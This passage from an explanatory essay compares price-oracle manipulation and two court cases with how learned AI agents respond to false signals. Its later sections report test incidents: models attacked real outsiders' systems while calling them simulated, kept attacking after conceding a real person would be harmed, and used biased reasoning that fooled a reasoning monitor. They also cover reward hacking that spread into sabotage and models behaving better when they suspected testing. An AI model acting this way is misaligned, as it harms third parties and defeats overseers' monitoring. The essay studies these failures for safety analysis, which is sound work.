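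So the defences probably worked against flash loans, and part of their effect was to push attackers toward the next cheapest attack. Xiao and colleagues' searches with AI agents showed that flaws in program logic are becoming a cheaper alternative.

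## Whether a program can be deceived: two court cases

When defences fail, people who lose money can go to court, where a judge may have to decide whether a distorted signal deceived the program or was an input its makers had agreed to accept. Courts have faced versions of this question in New York, after a deliberate manipulation, and in Singapore, after an accident.

### Three convictions overturned for two reasons

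In 2024, a New York jury convicted Avraham Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud for inflating the value of his collateral at Mango Markets and borrowing about $110 million against it. In May 2025, the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, threw out all three convictions.

The judge vacated Eisenberg's two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. *Mango Markets Guilty Conviction Overturned on Appeal* (Bathgate, Stansfield and Sohail, 2025) explains that Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and the judge held that New York was not the proper venue. His location has no bearing on whether he manipulated the market. The judge did not acquit him on these counts, and the Justice Department then had to decide whether to prosecute him on them again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets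 Fraud Case* (2025).

The judge did acquit Eisenberg of wire fraud, which means using electronic communications to get money or property by deception. Prosecutors therefore needed to show that he had misled someone. They argued that by pressing Mango's "borrow" button, he had implied that his collateral was valuable and that he would repay the loan.

DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* quotes the judge's reasons for rejecting both arguments. Mango's software measured the collateral's value automatically, so Eisenberg "didn't represent anything untrue" about it. Mango also had no terms of service, and the judge found no evidence that its borrowing function carried any obligation to repay. He wrote that the button could just as well have been labeled "access collateral".

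The first reason holds only if "value" means the reported price times the quantity. Mango's oracle reported real prices, but nobody could have sold the position for anywhere near the resulting figure. Eisenberg had raised the signal without making any statement about what it was meant to measure.

A forger would find it harder to use this defence. Whoever sent the malformed price update to Bonzo's oracle submitted a false statement about a token's value. By the judge's reasoning, then, the success of a fraud charge could depend on whether the defendant manipulated a price or forged it.

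Manipulative trading is also an offence in itself, but it can be hard to prove. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that prosecutors have responded by treating a defendant's trades as implied false statements. It presents the Eisenberg ruling as one of three recent decisions that show the limits of that approach.

The acquittal depended partly on Mango's lack of terms, so a platform that required users to promise repayment might get a different result. The ruling is therefore narrower than the theory that "code is law", meaning that people may do anything a blockchain program's logic permits. Some supporters of decentralised finance nonetheless see the acquittal as a victory for that theory.

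### The case for calling it fraud

Prosecutors appealed the acquittal and filed their brief on December 22, 2025. US law allows such an appeal because the jury had already convicted Eisenberg, so a higher court could restore the verdict without a second trial.

According to DL News, the prosecutors argue that the word "borrow" ordinarily implies an intention to repay. They also argue that Mango's users did not have to rely on the word alone, because the platform's user guide explained that borrowers had to pay interest and keep their health ratio above 0% until they repaid. (The equivalent threshold on Aave is 1.) The prosecutors add that fraud does not require a written agreement, since courts regularly uphold convictions of people who made false promises outside any contract.

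They also deny that the software makes the case special. Banks use programs to approve loans, and people controlled Mango's program too. Those people could change or pause it, and did so in response to Eisenberg's trades.

The bank comparison is strong. Suppose an applicant enters a false salary in an online form, and a program approves the loan before any employee sees it. Few people would say the bank had agreed to accept the false salary because its program did. If deceiving a program could not count as fraud, much of modern lending would have no protection against false applications.

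But unlike Eisenberg, the applicant in this example typed something false, so the prosecution depends heavily on the implied promise to repay. If borrowing from Mango included that promise, the evidence against Eisenberg is good, because six days earlier, in a private chat, he had described a plan to withdraw everything.

It is hard to say whether it did include one, because lenders of this kind rely on collateral rather than borrowers' promises. A rule about health ratios could be a duty that borrowers accept, or just an explanation of when liquidation begins. The guide's references to interest and repayment support the prosecutors' case and weaken the judge's remark that there was "just the word 'borrow.'"

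### Ether at 250 times the market price

In the Singapore case, nobody had tried to distort anything. Quoine ran an exchange where people traded ether for bitcoin, and the firm B2C2 traded there using its own software. Both were market makers, which keep a market active by constantly offering to buy and sell. Quoine did this through its Quoter Program, which took prices from other exchanges and accounted for about 98% of the market-making trades.

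The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) describes how this arrangement failed. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the Quoter Program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders for ether, and the number of offers on the exchange fell over the next six days.

Some customers had borrowed ether from Quoine to trade with. To check whether they could repay, Quoine's software simulated buying that ether from the offers on its own exchange. Unlike multiplying price by quantity, this method accounts for how the size of a position affects the price. But the offers on Quoine's exchange no longer resembled those elsewhere. On April 19, the software calculated that two customers might be unable to repay and began buying ether for them at the best available price.

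B2C2's software normally calculated its prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange. It could not run without a starting figure, so its main author, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when there were too few offers. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether. Once the exchange had almost no offers left, B2C2's software offered ether at the fallback price, and Quoine's software bought it.

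B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades. One customer's account held only about 13.5 bitcoin, but the software deducted more than 3,000 from it.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Under Quoine's user agreement, a filled order was irreversible. A separate risk warning on its website allowed it to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the trial court held that the warning was not part of the agreement. Some other exchanges had an express right to cancel such trades, according to the summary of the trial judgment in *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (Singapore International Commercial Court, 2019).

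B2C2 won at trial, and the Court of Appeal upheld the finding that Quoine had broken its agreement. B2C2 was entitled to damages but not to the bitcoin itself, because bitcoin's price had risen so much by the time of the trial judgment that handing it over would have caused Quoine substantial hardship.

### Why the courts asked what the programmer knew

Quoine's main defence was that its customers had bought the ether by mistake. Under Singapore law, an agreement is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term, such as the price, and the other side actually knew it. A court can also set an agreement aside if the other side didn't know about the mistake but ought to have, and took unfair advantage of it. Both rules require the court to examine what the other side knew, but nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

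Quoine suggested asking what the two sides would have known and agreed to if they had met on a trading floor just before the trades. Both courts rejected this as artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade through programs without knowing the terms in advance and had not bargained for a chance to review the results.

The courts looked at what the programmer knew. B2C2's software was deterministic, which the Court of Appeal defined as always producing the same output from the same input. It could do only what its programmer, Boonen, had set it to do. A court could therefore find out why the software offered ether at 10 bitcoin by asking why Boonen had chosen that price.

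Boonen had first set the fallback much higher, then reduced it to 50 and finally to 10. He wanted the software to keep running and B2C2 to be safe if it had to trade in a nearly empty market. He knew that the offer would appear if the exchange emptied, but thought there was no real possibility that anyone would accept it. The trial judge called this opportunistic but not sinister.

The legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik objected that a programmer cannot know about a mistake that someone else will make later. The Court of Appeal replied that the programmer need only have had that type of mistake in mind. It asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the offer, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that. The court also considered anything the programmer learned between writing the program and the trade. Someone who wrote the code innocently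 is therefore not protected if they later discover a mistake and leave the program running to profit from it.

The majority's test is easy to challenge on these facts because it is hard to imagine anyone knowingly paying 250 times the market price. The majority relied on the trial judge's findings about Boonen's motives, and appeal courts are slow to overturn such findings. Four of the five judges were in the majority, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020).

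The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He thought the test should be what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning the circumstances of the trades, and that such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong. He would have allowed the trades to be undone. The majority thought this amounted to giving the parties a last look at the terms, which they had given up when they left the trading to their programs.

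The majority also rejected Quoine's defence on the ground that the customers were mistaken about whether the exchange was working, not about a term of the trades. It compared the fault to a falsehood that Quoine had told its customers. If a customer accepted a trade because of that falsehood, the agreement would still stand if the other trader had no part in the falsehood and did not know of it.

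So a false signal can be like a lie, but the person who profits from it may not be the liar. By analogy, the liquidators in Aave's March 2026 error would be in C's position, unless they had written their bots to exploit faulty prices. At Mango, the person who distorted the signal also took the money. The comparison is limited because a criminal court in a fraud case decides whether the defendant deceived someone, while the Singapore courts were deciding whether an agreement was binding.

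### When nobody chose the response

A lie may be easier to prove when the system reads text. Eisenberg could point out that he had told Mango nothing false. But someone who feeds a trading agent an invented report of a chief executive's arrest has made a false statement in the ordinary sense, even if no person reads it.

The intentions of a learned system's makers are much harder to establish. The Court of Appeal described deterministic software as always giving the same output for the same input and being unable to develop its own responses to changing conditions. Hand-written software usually has both properties, but a learned system can have the first without the second. The trading agent built on GPT-4o-mini, for example, made the same decisions in all 150 repeats without added text, yet no programmer had chosen any of those decisions. Conversely, a programmer who makes a program pick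 between two prices at random has chosen both the prices and the random method.

The courts' reasoning depends on someone having chosen the program's response. They could question Boonen about the number 10 because he had picked it. Even if a neural network always gives the same response to the same input, that response comes from numbers that nobody picked, and the network's developers usually cannot explain any one of them.

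Neither court had to decide how to treat such a system, because the programs before them were deterministic. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, expected the law on a computer's "knowledge" to develop, particularly for artificial intelligence that could be said to have a mind of its own.

Suppose a company trains a trading agent with rewards for profit, in a simulated market where other traders' software sometimes fails. The agent might learn to offer ether at absurd prices whenever the market empties, because those offers are occasionally very profitable. It would behave like a program written to exploit mistakes, although nobody at the company had considered this possibility. A court that looked only at what the developers had in mind when they built the agent would find no fault with them.

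The other part of the majority's test would be more useful here, because it covers what the people running a program learn before the trade. If the company saw the absurd offers during testing and released the agent anyway, its records could show that it knew. Skipping the tests would not necessarily protect the company, because Singapore law treats deliberately shutting one's eyes to the obvious as actual knowledge.

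A court could also read the reasoning the agent wrote before it traded, but that would be weak evidence of why it acted. Written reasoning can leave out what matters, as it did after Google's accidental penalty.

Mance's approach would be the easiest to apply to a learned system, because it depends on how the trade would look to a reasonable trader and doesn't require anyone to have chosen the price. Its drawback is uncertainty about which trades will stand. A price 250 times too high is an easy case, but a reasonable trader could have mistaken the 2.85% error at Aave for an ordinary market movement, and that error also cost borrowers about a million dollars.

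## Where the comparison with learned AI systems breaks

The comparison with oracles is limited by differences in both the input and the rule. A lending contract applies a hand-written rule to one number about the market, while an AI agent built on a learned system gets much more information and applies a rule that came out of training.

### Doubting the signal

An AI agent can check its inputs against each other, so a false signal should be less dangerous to it than to a smart contract. Two investigations in 2026 tested this on agents that had treated real computers and people as part of a simulation.

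In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents from tests of its models' hacking skills. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a secret string. According to the instructions, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the real internet open, and the models broke into outsiders' systems. The instructions were a signal that was false by accident, like Moonwell's price for cbETH.

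The models saw plenty of evidence that the systems they were acting on were real. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site while describing the internet as simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognized such evidence only three times, in about 1% of its actions.

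Anthropic then replayed moments from the incident with the evidence changed. When it added signs of a real internet just before the model committed to its plan, the model mentioned that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of runs, as often as without the added signs. When Anthropic added a line stating outright that the machine was on the public internet, the model gave up that route every time, although in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

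The same model caused the incident that UK AISI discovered in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 test runs. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. No real-world harm followed, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

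This time the internet connection was deliberate, and the model itself produced part of the false signal. In long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its earlier work and continues from the summary. Here the summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replaced those words with neutral ones and let the model continue in a simulated copy of the test. They also inserted as many as 16 statements indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

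After about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

On this evidence, Mythos 5 seems to have acted like a smart contract. Morpho's app displays an independent market price that doesn't affect anyone's loan, and the model's answers about real people didn't affect its attack either. Caldarelli's warning about unverifiable inputs would then apply to both the model and the contract.

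But the inputs were good enough here, since copies of the same model read most of them correctly. Other models also responded to evidence. In another Anthropic incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional company. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

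Newer models seem to do better, though it is unclear by how much. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In a broader test by Järviniemi and colleagues, with 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 60% of runs, and the two newer models did so in 1% or less. The newer models also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested, which may be why they behaved better.

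All these replays were simulations, so a model that dismissed signs that they were real was right. That makes the results for GPT-6 Astra hard to interpret, because it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. This is less of a problem for Mythos 5, which kept attacking in cases where, if asked, it would have said that a real person would suffer.

Because learned systems can weigh evidence, they can also explain away a true signal, which contracts can't do. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 treated the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. Every invalid argument they found favored the conclusion that would let the model continue, whereas honest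 mistakes would sometimes have favored the opposite conclusion.

### False signals that outlast their correction

When Aave's cap returned to its proper level after four hours, the contract valued wstETH as if the error had never happened. Borrowers had lost money, but the contract still followed the same rule. A false reward during training changes the rule a learned system follows, and fixing the grader afterwards does not reverse that change.

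Anthropic researchers reported a clear example in November 2025. They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests and then trained it with rewards on real tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also began doing harmful things that nobody had rewarded, including attempting sabotage. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

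The same work found that preventing the cheating avoided the wider harm. More varied safety training reduced the harm, as did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. Although the damage lasted, it was therefore not permanent. The researchers had given the model knowledge of the cheats, so the experiment shows what false rewards can do more clearly than how often they do it. Denison's experiment on reward tampering has a similar limit.

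The same explanation may not apply to Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favored models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, whether or not the evidence supports it. They had no access to the training records and call their own evidence indirect. Anthropic, which did have access, looked back as far as its Claude 4 models and found no single cause.

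A false conclusion can also outlast its correction within one task, without any training. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, placing the reminder close to the points where the model had taken harmful actions. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but it stopped in only 40% when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. By contrast, a contract that receives a corrected price uses it for every loan that follows.

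False prices can leave lasting damage too. Bad debt remains after the price recovers, and a contract that has recorded a false temperature may keep paying out for a year. Developers can also go back to a version of the model saved before the false rewards, much as the operators of Cronos rolled back their ledger. Going back works when someone knows when the error began, as with Cronos, where it began with the Tectonic attack. With a model, developers may notice odd behavior months later without knowing which of many training tasks produced it, and going back would also discard everything useful the model had learned since.

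### Wrong goals from correct rewards

In every oracle failure described so far, the price was either false or accurate for a small sale but misleading for a large one. A learned system can go wrong even if its training signal was always correct.

In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. The robot that carries diamonds to a goal area could fail this way even if its camera works, its reward function is right, and nobody tampers with anything. If the goal area has a green floor in every training run, the robot earns full reward whether it has learned to bring diamonds to the goal area or to the green floor. When somebody later moves the goal area to a room with a gray floor, the robot may skilfully carry every diamond to the green floor instead.

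Maier and colleagues explain why training can produce such errors even when developers have chosen the objective perfectly. They divide the gap between the best possible rule and the one that training produces into three parts. Suppose a perfect classifier would misclassify 1% of future pictures. The best classifier that a given network can represent would misclassify 2%, so the network's limits add one point. The one that best fits the available training pictures would misclassify 5%, so the limited supply of pictures adds three points. The one that training actually finds would misclassify 6%, so the imperfect search adds one point.

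None of the three is ever exactly zero in practice, so Maier and colleagues conclude that a trained model almost certainly does not satisfy its objective, though by this standard even a gap of a millionth counts as a failure. Their more important point is that many different rules fit the same limited training data and give different results only on new examples. A classifier that has seen insects mostly on leaves may learn to detect leaves, and then fail when an insect sits on something else. Training tends to produce such shortcuts when they are simpler. More data removes particular shortcuts, but Maier and colleagues expect others to remain however large the models and datasets become.

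Uuk and colleagues rate goal misgeneralization in advanced AI agents "weakly plausible", the same as reward hacking, because the evidence comes from few studies or narrow experiments. The mechanism is well established in simple systems, but its importance in current ones is uncertain.

The parallel is defensible here because programmers take the same kind of shortcut. Morpho's example market prices cbBTC at the bitcoin rate. A programmer who had only seen the two prices move together might not notice the difference, just as the robot did not distinguish the green floor from the goal area. The floor could even count as a signal that the robot itself selected to stand for the goal area.

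The vocabulary still applies under that description, but it is much harder to use. Anyone can look up which rate the Morpho market uses and ask what might make it differ from the value of cbBTC. But nobody chose the green floor as a signal, and it isn't documented. Developers would first have to discover that the robot relies on it, probably by moving the goal area and watching what happens. Repairing the camera or securing the reward function wouldn't help, because both already work.

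### Checking the signal afterwards

A lender can estimate the size of its oracle's errors from its past sales of collateral. With an AI agent, there is often no comparable later event that reveals whether it acted as its developers wanted and for acceptable reasons.

Anthropic changed its account of the incidents for this reason. In July 2026 it described them as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. By September it had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward that belief, and that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on its statements. Anthropic had a record of every action and the model's written reasoning, but still could not determine what the model believed. It also used tools that translate a network's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where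 Mythos 5 had called its environment simulated, these tools found signs that it was representing the environment as real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the tools' output is sometimes fabricated.

Human approval does not show that an answer is correct either. If people prefer a wrong answer because they can't see the error, asking more people will confirm the preference. This is like a lender checking one price oracle against another that gets its prices from the same exchange.

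Tests before release are the obvious substitute for a sale, but UK AISI considers it much harder to test whether a model will misbehave given the chance than to test what it can do. A model may behave differently if it recognizes the test, while buyers of seized collateral have no reason to pay more because the lender is checking its oracle. Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous behavior realistically. Finding out whether an AI system would escape its developers' control, for example, would require giving it the opportunity.

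The contrast is weaker than this suggests, because many oracle prices are never tested by a sale. Most borrowers who repay take their collateral back, and a large sale in a thin market changes the price it was supposed to check. Some of what learned systems do is also easy to check. Cole and colleagues found that models did worse on hidden test cases than on the ones they could see, which is the kind of record a lender gets from sales. The difference depends on whether anyone can measure an outcome later. That is mostly possible for oracle prices and often possible for an AI agent's performance on well-defined tasks, but mostly not for its honesty, caution or reasons for acting.

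### Errors that nobody was looking for

An attacker like Eisenberg compares the loan with the cost of manipulating the price, and may go elsewhere if that cost is too high. Training can expose errors in the grader even when nobody is looking for them, because it produces many attempts and reinforces whatever scored well.

Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using a shortcut that fools the grader. The chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts uses it is then about 63%. Suppose the shortcut always earns a reward of 1, honest attempts earn 0.5 on average, and each round of training makes every behavior more common in proportion to its reward. Real training is more complicated, but under these assumptions the ratio of shortcuts to honest attempts starts at 1 to 999 and doubles every round. After ten rounds, slightly more than half of all attempts use the shortcut.

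The parallel could be defended on the grounds that this is still a comparison of gain and cost, measured in reward instead of money. If reviewers catch a fraction c of the shortcuts and give them no reward, the average reward for a shortcut is 1 − c. Shortcuts become more common only if 1 − c exceeds 0.5, so catching more than half of them should make them rarer.

That calculation works only if all shortcuts are equally easy to catch. Suppose 60% of shortcuts are obvious and reviewers catch all of them, but they catch none of the subtle remainder. Reviewers catch more than half of the shortcuts at first, but the obvious ones disappear after one round while the subtle ones keep doubling relative to honest work. Something similar happened in Google's accidental training run, where a penalty on openly discussed shortcuts left a larger share of unmentioned ones. Blockchain attackers also turned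 to other methods when lenders made flash-loan manipulation harder, but they had to think of those methods and decide to use them.

Training also does not make every error more common. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training records, but they did not become more frequent during training. Adding training tasks aimed at good conduct made such reasoning rarer on a separate test. Whether an error spreads depends on how it affects the reward, which developers can change.

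The difference in intention is also smaller than it first appears. The operators of the liquidation bots that seized cbETH at Moonwell had written programs to take any profitable liquidation. They had not gone looking for a missing multiplication. Conversely, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face set out to learn how their test worked, much as Eisenberg had looked through lending platforms. Deterrence, however, does not carry over to training, because a training process has no plan to abandon. A trader does, and the threat of prison, or of losing $320,000 in a pool, may change the trader's mind.

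### Failures that stay hidden

Moonwell's risk manager noticed the wrong price of cbETH within four minutes, but one of Anthropic's four incidents took place in January 2026 and the company didn't find it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did and wrote), missed a batch that included this incident. A second search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, from which an automatic scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. That search found no other case as severe.

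According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the first sign of trouble came on July 28, when its security team noticed unusual amounts of data leaving the research systems.

Biased reasoning can hide a failure from the programs meant to detect it. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' written reasoning after the fact and looks for sabotage and recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude, as the model had, that the environment was simulated. The monitor relied on the agent for its information, so it was no more independent than a second price feed that copies the first. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behavior.

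Outsiders usually see even less. Anyone can trace funds on a public blockchain, which is how independent researchers reconstructed much of the Nostra attack before Nostra published a full report. By contrast, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had to rely entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report they were reviewing. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

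The ledger also has gaps. It records that money moved but often not why, so the cause of the false prices at Vesu remained unclear. A wrong price that triggers no loans or liquidations may go unnoticed. A transcript can contain far more information. Anthropic published the transcript from the Mythos 5 incident, and no theft described here left as detailed an account of the attacker's reasoning. Much of the difference therefore comes from who holds the records, and companies or governments could change that.

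Some AI failures would be hard to count even with full access. A stolen loan costs the lender a definite amount, but an agent that gives slightly worse advice than it could, or takes a risk that happens to turn out well, leaves nothing to count. Immunefi can therefore compare oracle losses between 2022 and 2025, while a fall in reported AI incidents could mean better behavior, fewer searches for incidents or better concealment.

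### Which lessons carry over

| Lesson from price oracles | For learned systems |
|---|---|
| Sources that share a cause of error do not confirm each other | Unchanged; it also applies to monitors that read the agent's own reasoning |
| Limit what the system can do, using records that a false signal cannot reach | Unchanged |
| Good results with accidental errors do not predict results against an attacker | Unchanged |
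| Give the system a second source of evidence | Needs altering: test whether the evidence changes its actions as well as its statements |
| An attack pays when the gain exceeds the cost | Needs altering for training: reward replaces money, and nobody has to plan the attack |
| Ask what the signal stands for and who can move it | Needs altering: first find out which signals the system has learned to use |
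| Compare the signal with later outcomes | Needs altering: works for measurable tasks, but seldom for honesty or motives |
| Correct the signal, and the system works properly again | Fails if the false signal was part of training |
| If the signal is right and the code is sound, the action will be right | Fails, because the system may have learned the wrong goal |
| Judge how common failures are from known losses | Fails while developers hold most of the records and some failures leave no trace |

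The lessons that apply unchanged to learned systems do not require anyone to know how the agent decides what to do. A borrowing cap or a closed network connection works the same way whether a programmer wrote the agent's program or a training process produced it. After months of studying its models' reasoning, Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.
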